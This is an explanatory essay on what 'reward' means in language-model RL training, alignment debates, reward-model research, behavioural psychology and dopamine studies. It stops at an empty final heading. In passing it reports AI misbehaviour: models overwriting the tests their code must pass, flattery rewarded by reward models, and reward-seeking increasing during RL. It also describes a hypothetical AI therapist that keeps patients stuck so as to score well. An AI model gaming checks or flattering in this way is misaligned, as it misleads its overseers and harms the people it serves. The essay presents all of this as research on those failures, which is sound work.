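# What "reward" means in a language model's training text, and which meaning the model takes up

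## Why does it matter what a language model understands by "reward"?

In machine learning, reward is a number that scores what a system has done. Reinforcement learning (RL) uses such numbers to make some behaviour more likely and other behaviour less likely. Outside machine learning, the word is older and has a looser meaning. Police offer rewards for information, shops reward loyal customers, and psychologists reward rats. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, is trained on an enormous body of text containing all these uses before RL begins. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, have argued for years about whether RL produces systems that pursue reward. For language models, the argument also involves what the model understands by reward, because a system can act on beliefs about reward only if it has some notion of what reward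 is. A language model gets that notion largely from what people have written.

### From text to a score

Training starts with pretraining on a large collection of text, the pretraining corpus. The network is given a stretch of text and assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. The Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of its Olmo 3 models, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, including text from crawled web sources and academic PDFs. For the larger model, pretraining and two shorter follow-up stages took about 47 days, and everything after that took about nine. A corpus like this almost certainly includes RL textbooks,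 papers on dopamine, advice on training puppies and credit card terms.

Pretraining produces a base model, which does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name and then continued with calendar facts and fragments of old news. Developers therefore fine-tune the base model on examples of good answers and then, in most current recipes, apply RL.

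The RL stage is a loop. The model receives a prompt and produces an output, and a grader scores it. The grader may be a reward model, meaning a second network trained on people's preferences between answers, or a program that checks a sum or runs a set of tests. One prompt and one output usually make up a whole episode, with a single score for all the tokens in it. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters, θ, by a rule whose general shape is

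Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here s is the text so far, a is what the model produced next, and πθ(a | s) is the probability the model gave that output. The gradient term, ∇θ log πθ(a | s), is the direction to move the parameters to make the output more probable. Ψ is a number for how good the output was. The update moves the parameters in the gradient's direction if Ψ is positive and in the opposite direction if Ψ is negative.

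Ψ is often an adjusted score rather than the raw one. In REINFORCE Leave One Out, which Lambert describes, the model answers the same prompt several times, and the algorithm subtracts the average of the other scores from each score. Suppose a model tries a maths problem four times and succeeds twice, for scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Ψ is then 1 − 1/3 = 2/3 for each right answer and 0 − 2/3 = −2/3 for each wrong one. If all four attempts had succeeded, every Ψ would have been zero and the rule would have left the model unchanged.

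### Where the score goes

The score enters this rule as a multiplier and is not part of s, the text the model works from. A dog that sits for a biscuit tastes the biscuit, but a language model in ordinary RL has finished its output before the score exists. It starts the next episode with a new prompt, slightly changed parameters, and no record of how the last one went. Some algorithms, such as Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), also train a network to predict future scores, and that network learns from the scores directly. Even when the two networks share parameters, the score affects the parameters but does not appear in the text.

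A language model cannot learn what the reward signal is by observing it during training. Training may give the model a good sense of which answers score well. But the model has to learn that a grader produces a number, and that an algorithm uses this number to change the network, mostly from the text it reads.

People can put scores into the prompt on purpose. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) had a model attempt a task, scored the attempt, and wrote both into the next prompt with the word "Reward" before the number. They repeated this many times without changing the model's parameters. On a puzzle where the goal is to make 24 from four numbers using arithmetic, the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 improved as the record grew, and across their experiments performance dropped when they left the rewards out. They regard this as RL inside the prompt. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement*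 (2026) treats the same kind of set-up, with past attempts and rewards given as plain text to a frozen model, but its subtitle describes the process as closer to in-context learning, where a model picks up a pattern from examples, than to RL. On either account, the model's understanding of the label "Reward" has to come from earlier training.

### Word, concept and thing

Three terms help distinguish the word "reward" from what a model understands by it. A sense is one of a word's established meanings, as listed in a dictionary. A concept here means the internal representation a model uses to recognise and reason about something. A referent is the thing in the world that a word or concept picks out.

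In the textbook sense, "reward" refers during training to a number in the memory of the computers running the job. When a manager writes that approval is its own reward, the word refers to somebody's good opinion. A model could have separate concepts for these or a single blurred one that serves for both, and dictionary definitions wouldn't show which it has. A concept can also have nothing to refer to. When a finished model answers users and nobody is updating it, there is ordinarily no reward signal in the textbook sense, although the users still approve or disapprove.

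Researchers also lose track of what "reward" refers to. "Reward hacking" means scoring well by a route the designers did not intend, and *Confusion around the term reward hacking* argues that the phrase covers two different things. In some cases, RL strengthens behaviour that the training reward function scores too generously, as when a model learns to flatter because the reward model scores flattery highly. In other cases, a model cheats on a task described in its prompt, for instance by overwriting the tests its code should pass. The model can see those tests, but they may never have been used as a training reward. If specialists call both "reward", a model that learned the word from them may well conflate the two. This is a guess, but the possibility is a reason to study the model's concept in its own right.

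### Knowing about reward and wanting it

A model may understand the reward signal accurately without wanting reward. Wanting here means reward-seeking, which is choosing actions because of beliefs about what earns reward. Reward-seeking is also distinct from reward hacking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can skip difficult tests out of narrow habit, without reasoning about how anyone scores it. They also found that reward-seeking increased over one model's RL training.

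Many writers once assumed that a clever enough RL agent would seek reward, because it learns from reward. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher with a doctorate in RL theory, disputed this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), an essay that still frames the debate. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward. He argued that RL does not in general produce agents that are primarily motivated by reward.

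His first example is a person who eats pizza with friends and enjoys it. The brain's learning process then strengthens the thoughts that led to the enjoyment, which were mostly about the friends, the nearby shop and the slice on the plate. It can also strengthen the thought "this will activate my reward circuitry", but only if the person has that thought. If they do, enough repetitions might produce someone who cares about reward for itself.

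The same reasoning applies to an artificial agent. Suppose a person presses a button that delivers reward whenever the agent puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the computations active at that moment, which concern rubbish, so the agent comes to look for rubbish and bin it. If the agent later learns what the button does, it would have little reason to seize it, because pressing it would train the agent towards more button-pressing and away from the clean floors it has come to pursue. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward", which connotes pleasure, with "cognition-updater", which few people would assume an agent must crave.

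Turner argues that nothing in early training singles out reward as a thing to think about. An obvious objection is that an agent might think about reward early in training, do well, and have the thought reinforced. Turner replies that an agent working in a room with blue walls could equally well begin by thinking about making the walls blue, and nobody expects RL to produce an agent devoted to blue walls. On this account, other motives already drive the agent's behavior by the time it understands reward.

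In the first version of the essay, Turner wrote that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. In November 2022, Turner replaced this with a weaker claim that is closer to the formula above: reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. The change doesn't undermine the argument, but it makes it harder to say exactly which thoughts a given score will strengthen.

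Paul Christiano, first author of a founding 2017 paper on RL from human feedback, objected in the comments. He argued that a system that understands the world well will tend to score better by choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward than by trying to complete the task, because real graders never match the task exactly. Training should therefore come to favour the reward-directed policy. The essay had partly answered this by pointing out that evolution selected for genetic fitness but produced humans, who mostly care about other things. Christiano thought the analogy was weak. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, argued that reward and task completion both go with success in the first few examples, so an agent might end up pursuing either or both, and it is hard to predict which.

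Christiano's objection has more force for language models than for the rubbish collector. Graders of open-ended writing constantly make small mistakes, so a model that anticipates the grader has a steady but slight advantage. The objection also requires a reward-directed way of thinking for training to select. The blue-wall comparison fails on this point, because the pretraining corpus contains a great deal about AI systems that try to maximise their reward and very little about AI systems that long for blue walls.

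Turner had noted in 2022 that starting RL from a pretrained language model would change the initial computations in a way he had not analysed. In 2025 he retracted the step. He now holds that language models already understand reward, and even the idea of optimising it, before RL begins, so reward-directed thoughts can exist from the start and a high score can reinforce them. Other work gives some independent support to the general picture that RL works on what pretraining supplies. Ettinger and colleagues mention that when a benchmark's questions have leaked into a model's earlier training data, spurious rewards can raise its results as much as true ones. Lambert describes lighter kinds of post-training as drawing out what the base model already contains, but doubts that this holds for the heaviest RL runs.

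Turner still predicts that standard RL will not spontaneously turn a model into a reward optimiser. Under his test, a system with no instruction to maximise reward, and no training on demonstrations of it, would have to choose reward over task completion more than 70 per cent of the time across varied tasks, and would have to try to influence the reward signal itself. He does think this outcome is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because models may have absorbed the stereotype that smart AIs chase reward and may act it out. A second test is whether any such result would hold up in a model that had never read about RL or misbehaving AI.

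The retraction removes a reason to think reward-seeking is unlikely. It does not make reward-seeking the expected outcome, because thoughts about the task are also present from the start, and a high score strengthens those too.

### One concept or several

In the retraction, Turner wrote that models already know the reward concept "in some fashion", but it is an open question whether they have only one. A model might have a single concept that covers the training number, the rater's approval and the dog's biscuit, or several that share a word. The answer affects what RL could strengthen. A thought about pleasing the reader and a thought about raising a logged number can produce the same answer to a prompt and earn the same score, but lead to different behaviour when pleasing the reader and raising the number require different answers.

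The other open question is what happens to a reward-seeking model as it learns more. Peter de Blanc uses the term "ontological crisis" for the situation of an agent whose goal is stated in terms that its new picture of the world no longer contains or no longer clearly defines. An agent that had formed its idea of "reward" from experience alone might discover late on that its training involved a grader's score of 1, an adjusted value of 2/3 and a change to several billion parameters, and be unsure which of these it had been seeking. A language model has read about all of these beforehand. Perhaps it avoids the crisis because nothing it learns about its own training is new to it. Or perhaps it faces the same difficulty in choosing among meanings it already has, because nothing in the text determines which of them its goal was about.

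## What does "reward" mean in texts about machine learning?

Textbooks and papers on RL are probably a small part of a language model's training text about reward, but they are the part that describes the model's own training. Writers in this field define reward precisely, but they use the word for several quantities, sometimes within one paper, and readers have to work out from context which one they mean.

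### Reward, return and value

The standard textbook account describes an agent, which learns and makes decisions, and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward signal. The reward signal is a single number, however complicated the task. A robot that collects empty drinks cans might get +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. A program learning to escape from a maze might get −1 for every step until it is out, so a quicker escape gives a higher total.

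An action that costs something now may pay off later, so RL algorithms try to increase the return, which adds up the rewards from the present step onwards:

G_t = r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + ...

Here r_t is the reward for the action at step t. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps later adds 0.81 to the return.

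Nobody knows the return until the rewards have come in, so many algorithms work with an estimate. The value of a state is the average return expected from that state onwards. It depends on how the agent behaves, and it can be higher or lower than the reward. In a common teaching example, an agent moves at random on a five-by-five grid and gets a reward of −1 whenever it bumps into the edge. It gets 10 for leaving square A and 5 for leaving square B. With γ = 0.9, the value of A is only 8.8, because the agent lands at the edge of the grid and tends to bump into it. The value of B is 5.3, because the agent lands where it has a fair chance of reaching A or B again. If the agent learned to choose better moves, both values would change even though the rewards stayed the same.

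In the training of chat models, reward, return and value almost coincide, because an episode usually has only one score. According to Lambert's *RLHF Book*, γ is also normally 1. The return is then just the reward, and the value of a prompt is the average score the model would get on it. A language model can therefore read texts that carefully distinguish the three, even though the distinctions make little numerical difference in much of its own training. The distinctions matter more when an episode runs over many turns.

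### Where the reward comes from

Textbooks put the source of reward outside the agent, even when the circuits that compute it are inside the machine. A robot's motors and sensors also count as environment. The boundary marks the limit of what the agent can change at will, so an agent may know the exact rule behind its rewards and still be unable to alter it. They draw the boundary there because reward defines the task, and an agent that could set its own reward would have no task left. The agent's inability to change its reward is an assumption of the mathematical model, and a real system might violate it.

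In the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, an arrow shows the reward going from the environment to the agent, but the "agent" there includes the learning algorithm. A language model that applied the diagram to itself might wrongly conclude that it reads its own scores.

The textbook account also separates the reward signal from the reinforcement signal, which is the multiplier Ψ in the update rule. In the earlier maths example, a right answer had a reward signal of 1 and a reinforcement signal of 2/3. Both signals are numbers rather than objects or events. The textbook compares them to a signal inside an animal's brain, not to the food that triggers it.

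Textbooks commonly describe the agent's objective as getting as much reward as possible. Mathematically, this defines the problem the algorithm should solve. Someone who reads it as a claim about psychology will conclude that trained systems want reward, the inference Turner disputed. The pretraining corpus must contain many versions of this description, most without a warning about how to read it.

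### Can a reward express any goal?

Richard Sutton, who wrote the field's standard textbook with Andrew Barto, proposed the reward hypothesis. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a number the agent receives. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) worked out the conditions under which this is true in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*.

They treat a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. The hypothesis holds if and only if these preferences satisfy five axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Completeness requires a ranking of every pair of gambles, with ties allowed. Transitivity requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Independence requires that anyone who prefers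 an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble on A and C is exactly as good as B.

These four axioms guarantee a utility function u, which gives each history a number, and the average of that number ranks the gambles correctly. However, the utility of a history may depend on everything in it, whereas an RL reward normally depends only on what has just happened. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, deals with this. Put the same experience t in front of two histories A and B. The gap between them must then change by a factor γ(t), between 0 and 1, that depends on t alone:

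u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) · (u(A) − u(B))

If all five axioms hold, the utility of a history is the reward for its first step plus γ(t) times the utility of the rest. This is the return, except that the discount can vary from step to step.

Some ordinary goals violate the independence axiom. Bowling and colleagues discuss goals with a constraint, which a made-up example can illustrate. Suppose a delivery firm wants as many deliveries as possible, provided that its average safety rating does not fall below 0. Plan A brings 1 delivery and a rating of 0, plan B brings 5 and −1, and plan C brings 0 and +1. The firm prefers A to B, because B breaks the rule. Now suppose it must choose between two coin tosses, one between A and C and the other between B and C. The first averages 0.5 deliveries and a rating of 0.5. The second averages 2.5 deliveries and a rating of 0, which is allowed,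 so the firm prefers the second. This reversal violates independence, so no single reward function can express the firm's preferences.

Risk aversion causes a different problem. Suppose an agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance, then chooses whether to add 0 or 1. If it dislikes variable totals enough, it should choose the opposite of what it first received. A reward that depends only on the latest step can't express this preference unless the state includes the earlier result.

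The theorem also applies whether the preferences that define the goal are the agent's or a designer's. An agent with its own preferences can compute the reward from its observations. A designer, who may see things the agent can't, sends the agent a number instead. Language models fall under the second case. If the designer's preferences satisfy the axioms, a matching reward function exists, and Bowling and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for constructing it. Using it still requires somebody to state consistent preferences over everything a chatbot might do. The theorem also leaves open whether a system trained on the right reward function adopts the designer's goal.

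### Rewards fitted to comparisons

Nobody knows how to write down a rule for a good answer to an arbitrary question. Developers therefore collect comparisons, in which a judge sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one, and train a reward model to predict such choices. They usually make one by taking a language model and adding a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into one number, r. The training assumes the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

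P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that a judge will choose A 82 per cent of the time. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the judge's actual choice. If the judge chose A, the loss is 0.20, and training moves the two scores further apart. If the judge chose B, the loss is 1.70, and training moves the scores towards each other, with a much stronger push than in the first case.

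The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same prediction and loss, so a reward-model score has no natural zero, and a negative score does not mean that a response is bad. Because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, the data also don't determine how scores on one prompt compare with scores on another. In the maze, by contrast, adding 2 to each reward of −1 would make it +1, and the program would collect more reward by staying inside.

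The formula has a single r for everyone. If half the judges like jokes in an answer and the other half dislike them just as strongly, the best fit gives the joking and the serious answer equal scores, which matches none of the judges' views. The judges may also be language models. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) uses the same formula and describes preference data as noisy, varied in origin and often dependent on language models' judgements. So even when writers call this reward "human preference", the number differs from a person's attitude of approval.

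A reward model is a rough substitute for what the developers want, and a language model trained hard against it can drift into strange text that happens to score well. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a prompt x and a response y, training increases the average of

r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the model's responses, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. If a response scores 2.0 but has become 20 times as likely as it was at the start, then with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3, and 1.7 remains. Under this set-up the training algorithm does not maximise the reward model's score, even on paper. It maximises the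 score minus a charge for change.

### Rewards from tests and answer checkers

For some tasks, developers can go back to using a rule to calculate the reward. A program compares the final answer to a maths problem with a stored solution, or runs a set of tests on some code, and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Lambert and colleagues named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in 2024, and the model DeepSeek R1 made it famous soon afterwards. These numbers have a fixed meaning that reward-model scores lack. They still measure less than the developers care about, since a lucky guess with the right final answer gets the same 1 as a sound proof.

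One training run can use both sources of reward. According to the *RLHF Book*, the last stage of DeepSeek R1's training combined checkable rewards on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences. The algorithm uses both as scores. One score might record that a sum was right, and the next might be a reward model's estimate of whether a person would like the tone of a letter.

### One word for several things

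Researchers mean the signal when they report that the reward rose during training, and the function when they say they changed the reward between two experiments. When they complain that a reward is wrong, they mean that the function doesn't match what the designers wanted. Some papers use "true reward" for what the designers wanted, although no computer ever calculates it.

"Reward" can also mean value, partly because of how some networks are named. One common version of an outcome reward model predicts, at each point in a solution, how likely the final answer is to be correct. A value function predicts the expected return from the same point. If the only reward is 1 for a correct answer and γ is 1, the two predictions are nearly the same, though developers train the networks differently. The *RLHF Book* says that researchers disagree about what "outcome reward model" means, and that some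 use it for any network that checks whether an answer is correct.

Confusing reward with value can lead an assistant to pursue the wrong thing. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) begins with the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables better, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. In the second case, an assistant should look for healthier ice cream instead of cooking more vegetables. In RL terms, the vegetables give Alice reward in the first case but have only value in the second, as a means to health.

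Their mathematical example has three states. An agent waits in a common state with a reward of 0, and each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability ε. If it succeeds, it enters an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to a goal state with a large reward M. From the goal state, it returns to the common state. With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, a full round lasts 102 steps on average and gives a total reward of 99, or about 0.97 per step, which is the best the agent can do. The intermediate state has a reward of −1, but its value is about 97 higher than that of the common state because the large reward comes next.

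Marklund and colleagues then consider a faulty reward function r̂ that mixes the true reward r with the value V, apart from changes of scale and zero point:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

This β measures the degree of confusion and is unrelated to the penalty above. With β = 0.06, an agent that stays in the intermediate state forever collects a faulty reward of about 4.9 per step, compared with about 1.0 for going round. Its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion, however small, leads to this result if M is large enough and ε small enough.

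They also show how learning from comparisons can produce the confusion. The usual method assumes that people compare two pieces of behaviour only by the rewards earned within each. In practice, people also consider where each piece leads. Suppose they add the value of the final state to the rewards earned, and each comparison is between single steps from the same starting point. Given unlimited data and enough comparisons to link all the states, the learned "reward" equals the value function up to a constant. With longer pieces of behaviour, it is a blend of reward and value.

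Some evidence of this comes from outside the mathematics. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed on the top rung indefinitely. But the theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition to be too strict for real settings. Some mixtures also do no damage. They cite a result by Knox and others that rewarding an agent by its optimal advantage (how far each action falls short of the best one available) leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

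The problem seems more likely in longer conversations and tasks, because a chat model that writes one answer per episode has no intermediate state to stay in. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder, trained on people's choices between transcripts. People favour sessions in which a patient resists a compulsion for a minute, because that is a step towards recovery. Since a cured patient has no more sessions, the therapist could score best by keeping the patient repeating these one-minute successes indefinitely.

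### How much do reward models disagree?

Reward models built for similar purposes can rank the same responses quite differently, which suggests that they don't measure a common quantity such as what people prefer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) tested ten leading open reward models. They asked what single thing, person or concept is the greatest ever, and had each model score more than 7,000 possible answers from a website where volunteers rank such items. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The average between two reward models was 0.55, which means they put roughly 78 in 100 pairs of answers in the same order, compared with 50 by chance. The average between a reward model and the volunteers was 0.29, or about 65 pairs in 100. Five models ranked "Unconditional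 love" first, one ranked "Sports bra" first, and another ranked the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* first.

The question is unusual, and these models normally score whole replies, so the figures probably overstate the disagreement on everyday prompts. The volunteers were also not a representative sample. But the models had all done well on a public benchmark for reward models, so models can be good overall and still disagree.

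*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) examines a simpler case, in which ten reward models were trained independently on the same data. Their scores for the same response had variances between 3 and 14. These variances may overstate the models' disagreement, because the models' scores could differ by a constant, which would add to the variance without changing which of two responses scores higher. Such a constant would not affect rankings like those that Christian and colleagues compared.

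Part of the disagreement goes back to pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Meta's Llama lean towards words for agency, such as personal freedom and achievement, while those built on Google's Gemma lean towards words for communion, such as love and friendship. More preference data reduces the gap, but in one family of reward models, designed to preserve more of the original language model, a marked gap remained after more than 630,000 comparisons. The text that shapes a language model's idea of reward can therefore also shape the network that computes its rewards.

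The table lists the main things that "reward" can refer to in this literature.

| Sense | Kind of thing | Who or what produces it | Is it a number? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Score for an action or episode | The reward function | Yes |
| Reinforcement signal | Multiplier in the parameter update | The training algorithm | Yes |
| Reward function | Rule or program | Designers, by hand or by training a network | No, but its outputs are |
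| Return | Sum of rewards, usually discounted | Arithmetic on the reward signals | Yes |
| Value | Expected return from a state | The environment and the agent's behaviour; algorithms estimate it | Yes |
| Reward-model score | Prediction of which response a judge would prefer | A network trained on comparisons | Yes, but with no natural zero |
| Checker's result | Record of a pass or fail | Tests or a stored answer | Yes, often 0 or 1 |
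| "True reward" | What the designers want | The designers | Only if their preferences fit the axioms |

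## What does "reward" mean in texts about people and animals?

Most people who write the word "reward" mean something such as money for finding a lost cat, a Christmas bonus, or what a rat gets for pressing a lever, and have never heard of a reward function.

### Everyday senses

Dictionaries define the ordinary noun "reward" in slightly different ways. Wordsmyth, an online dictionary, gives two senses. One is money or something else of value promised for a service, such as catching a criminal or returning stolen property. The other is anything pleasing given in return for something done, with a man's praise as the example. Infoplease's *Synonyms of reward* lists more senses, including payment for a service, recompense for good or bad deeds (as in "the wages of sin is death"), an act meant to strengthen approved behaviour, an offer of money, and the benefit that results from an action.

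In most of these senses, somebody gives somebody else something they want, for reasons that vary. A customer owes a plumber a fee because they agreed on one, whereas a medal goes to someone who deserves it, even if nobody promised it. The benefit sense is looser, because a person can reap the rewards of regular exercise without anyone giving them anything. "The wages of sin" is also an exception, because the sinner doesn't want what they get.

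The reward signal in RL lacks the social parts of this picture. Nobody receives it as a finder receives £50, is pleased by it, or has to deserve it. A reward poster changes what people do before anyone has earned the money, because they read it and believe it. The reward signal changes behaviour only after the system has acted, whether or not the system has any beliefs about it. A language model that applied the poster's sense of "reward" to its own training might treat reward as something on offer.

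### Reinforcement in behavioural psychology

Behavioural psychologists wanted a word without these associations. B. F. Skinner, an American psychologist who studied how consequences shape behaviour, wrote in *Cumulative Record* that people were less likely to misunderstand "reinforcement" than "reward". In *Science and Human Behavior*, he defined a reinforcing stimulus only by its effect. To find out whether food reinforces lever-pressing in a rat, an experimenter counts how often the rat presses the lever, then arranges for food to follow each press and counts again. If the rat now presses more often, food is a reinforcer for that rat under those conditions.

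Skinner argued that sorting events by their effects is an ordinary empirical procedure, although it can look circular. It would become circular only if someone then explained food's effect by saying that food is reinforcing.

Under this definition, a reward need not be a reinforcer. A gold star is a reward even if the pupil works no harder for it. A scolding can be a reinforcer if a bored pupil misbehaves more often for the attention. Skinner's reinforcers also included negative ones, such as a loud noise or an electric shock, whose removal makes a response more likely. Someone who escapes a shock would probably call the escape a relief, not a reward.

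The definition does not refer to feelings. Skinner dismissed talk of giving a patient a "sense of achievement" as an explanatory fiction, because the therapist is reinforcing a particular action. He also thought asking people what reinforces them was unreliable, since they often notice the connection only afterward, or not at all.

"Reward" in the sense of a reinforcer is the closest to RL of all the senses outside machine learning, although a reinforcer is an event rather than a number. Like "reinforcer", Turner's suggested term "cognition-updater" was an attempt to remove the idea of pleasure from "reward". Psychologists never fully gave up the older word, however. *The Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, in American Scientist, describes a consequence that raises the probability of a response as "rewarding or, more technically, reinforcing", so a reader could reasonably take the two words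 as synonyms.

### Prediction errors and dopamine

Animals do not always learn from a consequence. *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) describes an effect called blocking. Experimenters first teach a rat that a light predicts food. They then present the light and a sound together, followed by food. The rat learns nothing about the sound, although food followed it every time. The usual explanation is that the light already predicted the food, so there was no surprise to learn from.

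RL has a formula for this kind of surprise, the reward prediction error:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

As before, r is the reward, V is the value of a state and γ is the discount rate. The states before and after the reward are s and s′. The error is positive when things turn out better than expected and negative when they turn out worse.

Suppose a mouse hears a tone and then gets a piece of cheese with r = 1, after which nothing else happens. On the first trial the tone means nothing to the mouse, so V(tone) = 0 and the cheese produces δ = 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If the value changes by half of each error, it rises to 0.5. On the second trial the error is 0.5 and the value rises to 0.75. After many trials the value is close to 1 and the cheese produces almost no error. If the experimenter then withholds the cheese, δ = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The mouse cannot predict when the tone will come, so with γ = 0.9 the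 tone itself now produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9.

Some brain cells that release dopamine behave in much this way. In experiments that Schultz and his co-authors review, monkeys learned to touch a lever when a small light came on, and got a drop of juice for it. Early in training, most dopamine neurons fired a short burst after the juice. Several days later, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' firing dropped below its normal rate when the juice was due, more than a second after the light. A piece of apple had the same effect as juice, but a puff of air on the hand did not.

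On this account, dopamine corresponds to RL's reinforcement signal, not its reward signal. A fully expected drop of juice, for example, is still a reward but produces no dopamine burst. Popular articles miss this difference when they call dopamine "the reward chemical". Schultz and colleagues use "reward" for the positive value a creature gives to an object, an act or an internal state, which changes with the creature's condition and experience. Schultz (2015), in *Reward*, points out that there are no reward receptors, so the brain must construct its own reward signals.

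### A challenge to the prediction-error account

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, trained thirsty mice to expect sugar water after a brief tone. One group waited a minute between trials and the other waited ten. On average, the first group needed 94 trials before they began to lick in anticipation, and the second needed 8.8. Both groups took about the same total time, so having more trials per hour did not help the first group learn faster. The dopamine response to the tone showed the same pattern, appearing after 36 trials in the first group and 3.6 in the second. Waits of 30 and 300 seconds also gave a tenfold difference, and the pattern held when the tone predicted a shock.

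Standard prediction-error models don't predict this. The formula gives the size of the error, but modellers are free to choose how much an animal learns from each error. They could make that amount proportional to the time between rewards, but the theory gives no reason to. Burke and colleagues favour a model in which learning works backwards, so that a reward prompts the animal to work out what came before it. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes this model as one in which the memory of earlier events fades more slowly when rewards are further apart. In this model, dopamine signals that a cue may have caused a reward, rather than an error.

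Defenders of prediction errors reply to the backward-looking model with evidence from a different kind of experiment. Animals learn that a cue predicts a reward, and then experimenters add extra rewards at other times, which weakens the animals' response to the cue. Qian and colleagues found that extra rewards weaken the response more when they arrive without warning than when a second cue signals them. If animals only looked back from each reward, both kinds should weaken it equally, because the original cue is missing in both cases. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, which reports this result and defends the backward-looking model, answers that animals may treat the two cues as one kind of thing. Each signaled reward would then still confirm that cues come before rewards.

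How to interpret the animals' behaviour is also in some doubt. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, which works within the prediction-error account, reports that responses in this kind of experiment follow the dopamine signal rather than the value of the cue. If so, licking is a less direct measure of what an animal expects than many experimenters assume. Qian's result counts against one rival theory, but it doesn't explain why mice with a tenth of the trials learned just as quickly, which remains a problem for the standard account.

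### Liking, wanting and learning

In the 1980s, most neuroscientists believed that dopamine produced pleasure. Animals given drugs that block dopamine gradually stop working for food, as if the food had lost its appeal. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) recalls that this evidence mostly convinced him until his laboratory tested pleasure directly.

The test used facial expressions to measure pleasure. Rats, like human babies, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. Drugs that disrupted dopamine did not reduce the rats' pleased reactions to sweetness. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine also reacted normally to sugar, although they no longer wanted to eat. Stimulating the dopamine system made rats eat eagerly but did not increase their signs of pleasure.

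Later studies found the same separation in people. Reducing dopamine's effects lowered how much people said they wanted more of a drug or food, but not how much they said they liked it. Some newer drugs for Parkinson's disease act directly on dopamine receptors, and 15 per cent or more of the patients who take them develop compulsions such as gambling or shopping. These patients don't seem to enjoy the activities more than before.

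Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson distinguish liking, the pleasure itself, from wanting, the pull towards a reward. Learning about rewards is a third component. The psychology textbook chapter *Reward Mechanisms of the Brain* treats these as related meanings of "reward", which can be something we like, something we want, or something that reinforces.

*Dopamine in the Brain* describes an experiment that separates wanting from learning, using mice genetically engineered to lack dopamine. Caffeine made the mice active enough to run through a maze, and they learned where the food was, which researchers discovered when they restored the animals' dopamine with a drug on a later day. The mice needed dopamine to seek the food, but not to like it or to learn where it was. Dopamine could still be a teaching signal, since Schultz cites experiments in which artificially exciting dopamine neurons caused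 animals to learn. But the mouse experiment suggests that brains have more than one way of learning about rewards.

Berridge's "wanting" is also narrower than the everyday word. It means an urge that need not involve any belief about the reward, or even awareness of it. For example, under some conditions cocaine addicts will work for doses too small for them to feel. Reward-seeking, as defined earlier, requires beliefs about what will be rewarded, so it is closer to what Berridge calls cognitive desire. A language model can't learn this difference from a sentence such as "dopamine makes animals want rewards".

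### Approval

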